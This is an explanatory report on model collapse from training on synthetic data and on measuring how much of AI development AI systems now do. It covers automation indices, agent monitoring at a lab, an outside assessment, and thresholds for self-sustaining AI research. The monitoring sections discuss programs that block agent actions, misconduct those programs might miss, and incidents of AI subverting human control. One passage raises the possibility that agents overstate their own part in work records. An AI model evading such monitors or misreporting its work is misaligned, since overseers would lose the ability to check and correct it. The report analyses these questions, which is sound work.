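The 1 per cent loss per round comes from dividing by *n* when estimating the variance, and dividing by *n* − 1 instead corrects it only on average. With that correction and no human data, the average variance stays at 1 because a few runs become very wide, but the variance of a typical run still falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value in 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero even with the correction.

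The example shows that a small, steady supply of human data can keep the curve from getting worse, though it doesn't make the curve better. We can't use the example to estimate how much human data a language model needs, because a single bell curve has no separate rare topics to lose, nobody filters its output, and the human data come from a world that never changes. The example also assumes that the developer can tell human data from synthetic data, which is data generated by a model.

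### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the training sets for Meta's first three Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. They compared two policies: replacing each round's data with the new model's output, and adding that output to all the earlier data.

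The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the stories with model-generated text, the error rose in every configuration. When they added the generated text to the stories instead, the error stayed level or fell. Adding text also gave later models more training data, so the researchers tested entirely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly, so keeping the original stories had a benefit that more data alone did not provide.

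For a simple linear model, they could work out the error exactly. Suppose each round adds *T* data points with noise of variance σ², and the model has *d* numbers to learn. The first round's error is *E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). After *n* rounds:

- with replacement, the error is *nE*;
- with accumulation, it is *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*.

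Accumulation works because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the dataset when they are added, so their noise adds only *E*/*i*² to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100*E* with replacement and 1.63*E* with accumulation. If the dataset grows but is fully synthetic, the error is about 5.2*E* and continues to rise slowly without limit.

No new human data enter the accumulating loop after the first round, and by round 100 the original data are 1 per cent of the pile. The accumulation result is the best evidence that a training loop could stay sound on a fixed archive of human work, but it has some gaps. Image models trained on photographs of faces did get worse under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement, and stopped producing details such as glasses. The children's stories were not human data, since earlier GPT models had written them.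 *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also notes that, in theory, avoiding collapse depends on certain mathematical regularity conditions even with accumulation.

The speed of collapse also depends on how a model generates text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that, under replacement, error rose faster when the model chose words less randomly. In the *Nature* experiment, models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which tends to leave out unusual text, so collapse may have appeared faster than it would with ordinary sampling.

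### Why the newest results seem to conflict

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises research in different settings, which has found that mixing in synthetic data does serious harm, limited harm or no harm, or even helps. At one extreme, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. At the other, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves, for repeated fitting of bell curves, that any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and that even a share that shrinks to zero can prevent it if it shrinks slowly enough.

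Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of "collapse". In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem, collapse means error that grows without limit. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, define it as error much larger than the same amount of real data would have produced. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the linear model's error is 1.63*E*, which isn't collapse by the first definition. It is severe collapse by the second, because 100 batches of real data would have reduced the error to *E*/100, about 160 times smaller.

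The 0.1 per cent result is about whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows, not whether it gets worse with each round. An archive of human work might be enough to prevent decline but not to let a developer improve the model by generating more text.

Researchers also disagree about how much real data is needed, and nobody has found a percentage that holds for every kind of model. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data do not work in practice, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier studies implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. Its example of a model that stays stable throughout uses 90 per cent fresh real data in every round. Even the optimistic bell-curve paper finds that the estimated mean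 approaches the true value more slowly as the real share nears zero, so a long-run result may be of little use after ten rounds.

A small percentage of a training set can also be a large amount of text. One per cent of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million books of 100,000 tokens each.

### Models that train on one another's output

In most of these studies, a model trains on its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another when the second trains on the first's output. Human data are a source with no incoming arrows. A model that never changes also counts as a stable source, since its errors can't build up.

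In their analysis, a model's error stays under control if every model that feeds into it, directly or through others, draws on a stable source such as human text, either itself or through other models. Suppose that laboratory A trains a model only on that model's own output, while laboratory B trains one on human text and A's output. A's model collapses, and so does B's, despite the human text. If A also used some human text, the error in both models would stay under control. One developer's closed loop can therefore damage another developer's model, but a model can also do well on purely synthetic data if the models that generated the data draw on a stable source.

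Learning from other models can be useful. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained one language model on science questions and another on primary-school maths. Both also trained on the same collection of books. In each later round, the models trained on a mixture of their original data and text the two models had generated.

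The largest models tested had about 3 billion parameters. After eight rounds with half the data synthetic, the science model's prediction error on maths fell from 1.8 to 1.2, whereas with no synthetic data it rose to 2.1. The maths model's error on science also fell, from 3.5 to 2.6, and both models did about as well as before on their own subjects. With only synthetic data, the maths model's error on maths rose from 1.0 to 1.3.

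The models also became more alike. In a test with Llama models, the similarity of their answers to science questions, where 1 is the closest possible match, rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data were synthetic and fell slightly when none were. Exchange between models spreads what each has learned from people, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has, and it adds less as the models become more alike. Even the all-synthetic runs used human input, because the models wrote their text in response to prompts from the original datasets.

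### How much real data guarantees stability

A mathematical guarantee for mixed data comes from Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. Retraining is stable, in the sense that a model which starts near the best achievable one moves closer to it each round, if

λ(1 + *Lε*/*α*) < 1/2

Here λ is the number of synthetic examples per real example, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. The symbol α is how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from that best model, and *L* is how much that sharpness can vary between data points.

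Under this condition, real data must outnumber synthetic data by more than two to one if this type of model fits the data perfectly (*ε* = 0), and by a wider margin if the fit is worse. If *Lε*/*α* is 0.5, for example, the ratio must exceed three to one. When the condition holds, errors shrink from round to round. With a perfect fit and one synthetic example for every four real ones, each round reduces a small error to a third of its size.

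This requirement looks far stricter than in the bell-curve example, where training was stable with 1 per cent human data. But the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, so a loop that breaks it could still be stable. In the experiments, one type of image model remained stable on small everyday pictures with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On photographs of faces, the same type was stable only with less than half as much synthetic data as real. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. Bertrand and colleagues show that with a finite number, the model very probably stays near the best one but need not reach it.

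The theorem holds even if the real data is the same set of examples every time. As with accumulation, developers need to keep human data, but people do not need to produce more.

### When people adapt to the model

The discussion so far has treated human data as a fixed standard, but a model can change the data people produce. A programmer who uses a coding assistant every day may start to write code the way it does, and her code then goes into the next training set. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases, in which a model changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely.

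They show that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

In this condition, ε measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how strongly the training objective curves towards one best answer, and β measures how much the direction of training changes when the data or the model change. The condition requires that people not react too strongly compared with how firmly the data determine the model. When it holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is less than 1.

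If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app might predict a jam on a road, so drivers avoid it and it stays empty. The retrained app then predicts no jam, the drivers come back, and the road fills up. The app keeps alternating between the two predictions forever.

Even if a loop settles, it may not settle on the model with the lowest error. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the strength of the model's prediction. Starting from zero, repeated retraining gives strengths of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. The error is lowest at a strength of 0.33, because stronger predictions make the coin easier to predict. A developer who aimed directly for the lowest error would therefore be rewarded for making the outcome more predictable, which may not be what anyone wanted.

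Human data also becomes a weaker standard as people adapt to the model. In the bell curve example with 10 per cent human points, those points normally pull a centre that has strayed 10 per cent of the way back each round. If people have moved half as far as the model in the same direction, the pull is only 5 per cent. If they have moved just as far, there is no pull, even though the points still came from people.

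Both theorems describe idealised training problems. Large neural networks do not meet Perdomo and colleagues' requirement of a single, firmly curved optimum, so the theorems' conditions show what stability depends on but don't give safe settings for a commercial model.

### Putting a verifier in place of people

A developer can also train the model only on outputs that a verifier accepts. *Preventing Model Collapse* mentions this filtering as an alternative to adding human data, and self-play and checkable rewards work because of it. A simple calculation shows why the verifier doesn't have to be very accurate, and why it can still ruin the result.

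Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right. A verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and the next model produces right and wrong answers in the same proportion as the accepted set. The ratio of right to wrong answers triples each round, so the share of right answers rises from 60 per cent to 82 after one round and 93 after two. This improvement requires only that the model is sometimes right and that the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

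Now suppose that 2 per cent of the answers contain a flaw the verifier never catches, perhaps because those answers sound especially confident. The verifier accepts all of them but still only 90 per cent of the correct answers.

| Round | Answers that are right | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% |
| 30 | 56% | 94% |
| 50 | 13% | 99% |

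For the first few rounds, the verifier removes ordinary mistakes and the model improves. After that, the verifier's small bias toward the flawed answers compounds while the acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that rate would see steady progress. A-Evolve-Training showed a milder form of this problem when its internal scores rose but its outside score did not.

People could prevent it by inspecting some of the accepted answers. If they checked a random tenth and threw out the flawed ones, flawed answers would survive 90 per cent of the time, as often as right ones, and their share would stop growing. If people checked more than a tenth, the share would shrink; if they checked less, it would grow more slowly, but flawed answers would still take over eventually. Inspection therefore has to reach a threshold that depends on how biased the verifier is, whereas in the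 bell-curve example any steady amount of human data was enough to stabilise the results at some level. Improving the verifier would lower the threshold, but someone would first have to notice the verifier's flaw.

Training without new human data can also lose variety, even when every answer is checked correctly. A proof checker that never makes a mistake will still accept a thousand versions of the same easy theorem. A verifier can therefore replace human judgement of whether an answer is right, but it does not supply the range of problems, questions, stories and odd requests found in human data. *Screening Collapse* cites work showing that biased selection of samples can speed up the loss of variety.

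### Whether AI use thins out the public record

An archive of human work will go out of date unless people add to it, and AI may reduce how much they add in public. The usual example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Documentation collected by Vu and colleagues lists it as a training source for Microsoft's early Phi models, and lists the wider Stack Exchange network as a source for the first Llama. The number of new posts has fallen since chat assistants became popular. When programmers ask an assistant instead of the site, they leave no public question or answer for others to correct or learn from.

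Posting could also have fallen for reasons other than assistants. A site that has already answered most common questions needs fewer new ones, strict moderators can put newcomers off, and discussions can move to private chat groups. Researchers can test these explanations by comparing the site with similar forums whose users can't get a good assistant, or whose subjects assistants handle badly. If posting on those forums holds steady, assistants are the more likely cause. The type of post lost also matters, because a future model would hardly be affected by losing the hundredth version of a beginner's question but could be much worse off without the first report of a fault in new software.

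A separate problem is that AI-written text makes human posts harder to find online. Vu and colleagues cite a finding that up to 40 per cent of the content on popular sites such as Quora, another question-and-answer site, is now AI-generated. That doesn't show that people are writing less. If people used to write 100 posts a week, a 40 per cent AI share could mean that they still do and models have added 67, or that the total is still 100 and people now write only 60. Either way, a developer who can't find the human posts can't keep the human share of the training data steady. Paying people for fresh data may not solve this, because Wu and colleagues cite evidence that the labels online workers produce also contain AI output.

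Many of the questions people used to ask on public forums are now in the logs of the companies that run AI assistants. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of genuine human interactions with AI systems would become more valuable as model-written text spread, and that developers who had collected web data early would have an advantage. A company with millions of users can still see what people are asking this month and where its answers failed them, while a newcomer with no users has older archives and a web where it is increasingly hard to tell human writing from model output.

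## Measuring how much of AI development people still do

Besides contributing training data, people also do the work of building the next model. Finding out how much of that work they still do requires looking inside an AI company to see who did what.

### A list, a rating and a weight

The measurer starts by listing the tasks that make up the work, then rates each one by how much of it people did. Each task also needs a weight, since choosing what to build matters more than restarting a crashed program. The human share is the weighted average:

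human share = (*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *h* is the share of a task that people did, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the task's weight. Repeating the measurement some months later with the same task list and weights can show a trend.

The choice of weights can change the answer completely. Imagine a small laboratory that does 100 tasks in a month:

| Task | Times a month | Staff hours each, now | Staff hours each, before AI | Who leads |
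|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed training run | 60 | 0.25 | 2 | AI |
| Write a data filter | 30 | 0.5 | 4 | AI |
| Design an experiment | 8 | 10 | 10 | A person |
| Choose a goal for the next model | 2 | 20 | 20 | A person |

AI leads 90 per cent of the tasks by count. Its share is 20 per cent (30 of 150 hours) if tasks are weighted by the hours staff now spend on them, and 67 per cent (240 of 360 hours) if they are weighted by the hours they took before AI.

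The 67 per cent figure is the best of these for following a trend because it doesn't depend on current staff hours. Those hours shrink as soon as AI takes over a task, so a measure based on them gives the task less weight just when a machine starts doing it. Statisticians who track inflation avoid a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. But even the 67 per cent figure doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, and a badly chosen goal could waste the whole month's work.

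### From AL0 to AL5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has proposed a scale for the ratings with six automation levels. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the lowest level and the top three:

- *AL0*: AI has no part in the work.
- *AL3*: AI collaborates. It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- *AL4*: AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
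- *AL5*: AI works alone. It would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

AL1 and AL2 cover lesser degrees of help. The levels are ranks, so averaging them makes little sense. A company with half its work at AL1 and half at AL5 would average AL3, even though people and AI would not be collaborating closely on any of it. A closed loop needs AL5 at every step, because people still take part at every lower level.

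### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes three kinds of measurement, one of which is a prototype index that applies this scale to the company's own work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks by sampling its work records, messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

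In February 2026, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. By August it led about 26 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the work was then at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves roughly two-thirds of the work at AL3, where a person directs the AI closely.

The rapid rise in AL4 work changes how people take part, but someone still writes the prompt for each task and supervises the result. If Anthropic moved all its work to AL4, Claude would lead 100 per cent of it and the loop would still be open. The ratings also don't measure whether the supervisor is needed. A task is rated AL4 whether its supervisor catches a serious error every week or approves everything without changing the outcome.

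### Whether the rise could be an artefact

Claude models supplied the ratings, so they might overstate Claude's role. Suppose AI really led 10 per cent of the work, and the grader correctly rated 95 per cent of those tasks AL4 but also gave that rating to 15 per cent of the others. The index would then be 23 per cent. But a grader that lenient would also have rated at least 15 per cent of February's work AL4, and Anthropic reported less than 1 per cent. Constant leniency therefore can't explain the rise, but increasing leniency could, for example if AI agents now write more of the records that the grader reads and overstate their own part in the work.

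Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. People could check Claude's ratings with little effort by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing them. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

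A changing list of tasks is a different problem, because AI affects which tasks a company takes on. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done. Such jobs raise AI's share of the work without taking any away from people. Suppose AI leads one of a company's 100 tasks. The company then adds 34 chores that nobody would have bothered with before, and AI leads them all. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, although people are doing the same work as before.

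New chores probably account for only part of Anthropic's rise, since its staff also describe giving up work they used to do. One employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Still, the index's list comes from July 2026, after AI had changed the company's work. If Anthropic used that list to rate February, it would have included chores that had only recently become worthwhile and left out any that had disappeared by July. A second version of the index based on an older list would show how much the choice of list affects the result.

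Equal weights could also mislead. If each of the 378 detailed categories counted the same, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them. Moving a category such as tidying log files to AL4 would raise the index as much as moving the choice of the next model's design. A company could automate almost every category and still depend on a few people for the decisions that determine whether the model is any good.

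### Who writes the code

The most widely quoted measure is a simpler one, the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (added to the shared body of software it runs) in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025. Anthropic counts the merged lines it can attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically, not typed by a person. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

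Other companies report similar shares. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers approve the AI-generated code, so people still take part in producing it.

People can write a smaller share of the code without writing less of it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent was 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers were probably not typing more than before, given the automatically generated code in the remainder and what employees say about their own work, but the share alone does not show whether they were.

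Lines of code also differ in value. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic itself says that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a broader complaint, calling Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch", Tom's Hardware reports. He argued that the company had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. He is right about what the code figures show. They cover coding, where AI already does most of the writing, and a model could write all the code while people still chose all the goals. But the essay also contains other evidence, some of it about the choices that guide research.

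### Who picks the better next step

Much of research consists of deciding what to try next. To test how well Claude does this, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher's choice took the session off course for a while. Anthropic then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

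Suggestions from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's next move 51 per cent of the time. Those from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher could have done better, so the models only had to improve on a choice that had gone badly. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

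Neither percentage shows how often a model would beat a researcher in ordinary work. That depends on *g*, the proportion of research decisions that are detours. If every decision resembles one sample or the other, and if the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview, the model wins this often:

0.64*g* + 0.20(1 − *g*)

If one in ten of the researchers' decisions is a detour, the model wins about 24 per cent of the time. It would win more than half the time only if at least 68 per cent were detours, which seems implausible for skilled staff. On this evidence, letting the model make every decision in early 2026 would have made the research worse.

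The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, chance could move each result by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so the 13-point rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. Another weakness is that nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the researcher's choice with a guess about the outcome of the model's.

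### When AI runs the whole project

A project combines many such decisions and ends with a result that people can examine. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other.

Researchers measure success on this problem as the share of a gap that a method closes. At the bottom of the gap is the weak supervisor's own score, and at the top is the strong model's score after training on correct answers:

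share closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, a method that scores 70 has closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6. The agents closed 97 per cent, which would be 79.4, in 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing power.

The comparison favours the agents because they had more time. Two people working 40 hours each would have spent 80 hours in a week, a tenth of the agents' total, and might have closed more of the gap if they had continued. The result is still an impressive demonstration of what money can buy, because the agents cost only about $22.50 an hour and a company can run many of them in parallel.

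People did none of the experiments, but they had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule before the agents started. Without that work, the agents would have had no way to judge progress. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a high score on the chosen problem was an imperfect guide to what the company wanted. Someone had to look beyond the score to find that out.

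OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher and aims to have one by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such a system's success rate would be a poor measure of its independence, because it would count a task that a person rescued the same as one the system completed alone. Counting interventions would help, but only roughly, because some matter much more than others. A person might supply a missing password in one case and abandon a hopeless approach in another.

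Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve and came close to the maximum, but much research has no such score. To test agents on that kind of research, an outside group could give them the question behind an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to judge the result. The authors know better than almost anyone what a good answer would look like, though they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

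If the agents in such a test did all the engineering but the authors rejected the result, a count of tasks would put the human share near zero even though the agents had not produced research that an expert would accept. If the authors accepted the result, that would be better evidence that agents can work without a scoring rule written by people than a high score would be. In either case, a handful of papers would be too few to establish a success rate.

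### Fifty transcripts a week

Supervision is the part of the work that remains at AL4, and Anthropic has published figures on one layer of it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month, it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

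A second program reads the transcripts of what agents have done afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people, or roughly 1 in 2,000 of those flagged.

People read a far smaller share of all transcripts. The program flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, according to Business Today. If that rate applies to the same weekly total, the program reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people read one for every one to two million. At half an hour each, the 50 cases would take one person 25 hours, so this layer of review might not fill one full-time job.

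These figures show that people directly review a very small share of the transcripts in this kind of monitoring. They don't measure all human oversight, because engineers also supervise the agents they put to work. They also don't show whether people are needed. The 50 cases may be the ones that no program can judge, in which case a few hours of human attention could be decisive. The programs may also miss a kind of misconduct altogether, and then people would need to review transcripts that the programs don't pass on to them.

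Reading a random sample of the other 99,950 flagged transcripts would help to settle this, but the sample would have to be fairly large. If people read 300 and found nothing serious, the true rate of serious cases could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 1,000 missed cases every week.

### An outside assessment

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to much more than outsiders normally see. The blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their list of this material, which includes headcounts, records attributing progress to particular staff members, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also held about 15 interviews.

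METR mainly investigated the speed of progress, but it also asked about the division of labour. Staff said that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that the role of autonomous contributions would soon grow. This agrees with the index, on which most of the work was at AL3 in August. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated how much more productive AI made them.

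ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is closer to evidence that people are needed than any percentage of tasks, because it concerns the contributions that matter most. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

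Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

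The assessment also bears on how far to trust a company's reports about itself. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much development was accelerating, although a company preparing to sell shares to the public might be expected to exaggerate what its product can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A company that sells AI and also sets its own safety thresholds has reasons to report high numbers in one document and low numbers in another, so it would be a mistake to correct all of its figures downwards.

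### Measures that need fewer judgements

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that depend less on someone rating each task. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on computing power and equipment rather than wages. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on staff, so its capital share is 60 per cent. If it replaces half its staff with AI agents and spends the savings on computing power to run them, the share rises to 80 per cent. An outside auditor could check both numbers against the accounts.

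The capital share also responds to other changes. Larger training runs raise it even if every employee keeps the same job. Competition for researchers lowers it by pushing up wages. If the laboratory's wages doubled and nothing else changed, its capital share would fall from 60 to 43 per cent. Anyone using the measure would therefore need to separate the computing power used to run AI agents from that used to train models, and to report headcount alongside cost.

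Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how researchers divide their time. When AI takes the lead on a task, the people who used to do it might leave, or they might spend the same hours checking results and choosing experiments. Anthropic's index would look the same in both cases because the human share of tasks falls, but time records would show that the amount of human work falls only in the first.

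Another proposal is to count incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. The count would help show whether oversight is keeping up as people hand over more work, but it also depends on the amount of monitoring. A company that halved its monitoring might record fewer incidents and appear safer, so it would have to publish the number of transcripts it checked along with the number of incidents it found.

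## Estimating whether the loop would sustain itself

AI agents could do most of the work in a laboratory without accelerating progress, because their extra effort might only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much the agents would have to add for progress to accelerate, using a model adapted from economists' work on technological growth.

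### Three links in a loop

The loop works by improving algorithms, the methods developers use to train models. A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to reach the same capability, so a developer can build a more capable model on the same chips. That model adds to the developer's research effort, which leads to further improvements in the algorithms.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 3 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. Research effort then rises by 1.5 per cent. What this achieves depends on the *return to research*, which is how much more efficient algorithms become for each 1 per cent of extra effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty. With a return of 1, the extra effort supports a further gain of 1.5 per cent, which is larger than the gain that started the cycle. With a return of 0.5, the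 further gain is only 0.75 per cent and the loop weakens. Acceleration therefore sustains itself when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

To see where this comes from, let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms and *R* the research effort. For small percentage changes:

change in the growth rate of *A* = λ × (change in *R*) − β × (change in *A*)

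Here λ is how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly discovery gets harder. If a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises *R* by *e* per cent, the growth rate changes by λ*e* − β per cent, which is positive when (λ/β)*e* is more than 1. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, and *e* is the product of the other two responses. When *A* grows at a constant rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*, so researchers can estimate the return from historical data.

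### Fifteen per cent more research per point

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

With those values, research effort must rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point on the index for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research over 15 per cent more productive.

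The actual response seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which gives the loop a strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points for the loop to reach the threshold.

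### Why the fourfold gain is probably too high

The figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 Anthropic staff estimated how much Claude raised their output. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. Respondents had to guess what they would have produced without AI, and they may have counted low-value extra work. METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range.

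Research effort also includes computing power for experiments, as well as staff output. If labour accounts for a third of total effort, a fourfold rise in staff output would raise the total by about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. A third is roughly the share of training costs that one estimate assigns to researchers' salaries.

One correction would raise the estimate. In a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. If Anthropic's engineers had also started out a fifth less productive with AI than without it, a later fourfold gain would be a fivefold rise, or 10 per cent per point, which is still below the threshold.

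The average may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20 per cent, a fourfold gain would have required the last eight to add about 15 per cent each, which is right at the threshold.

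### How much the other numbers matter

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. The table holds the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and the response of capability at 6.5.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
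| 3 times (the main calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times (the highest estimate, for the whole development process) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a response of 9 per cent would be enough, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Laboratories now run so many agents that research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

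Another way to estimate the response is from the share of a company's research budget that goes to AI agents. Older data suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. If agents account for half the budget, each point raises research effort by half that percentage. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, agents would need just over half the budget if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, while even the entire budget would fall slightly short if it is worth 15 per cent. Companies do not publish this share, and the method does not account for the possibility that a better model can do work that no number of weaker copies could.

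### A staffed loop can amplify and an empty one can fade

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes a similar threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use to judge whether an outbreak will grow:

reproduction number = gain × surviving fraction / hardness

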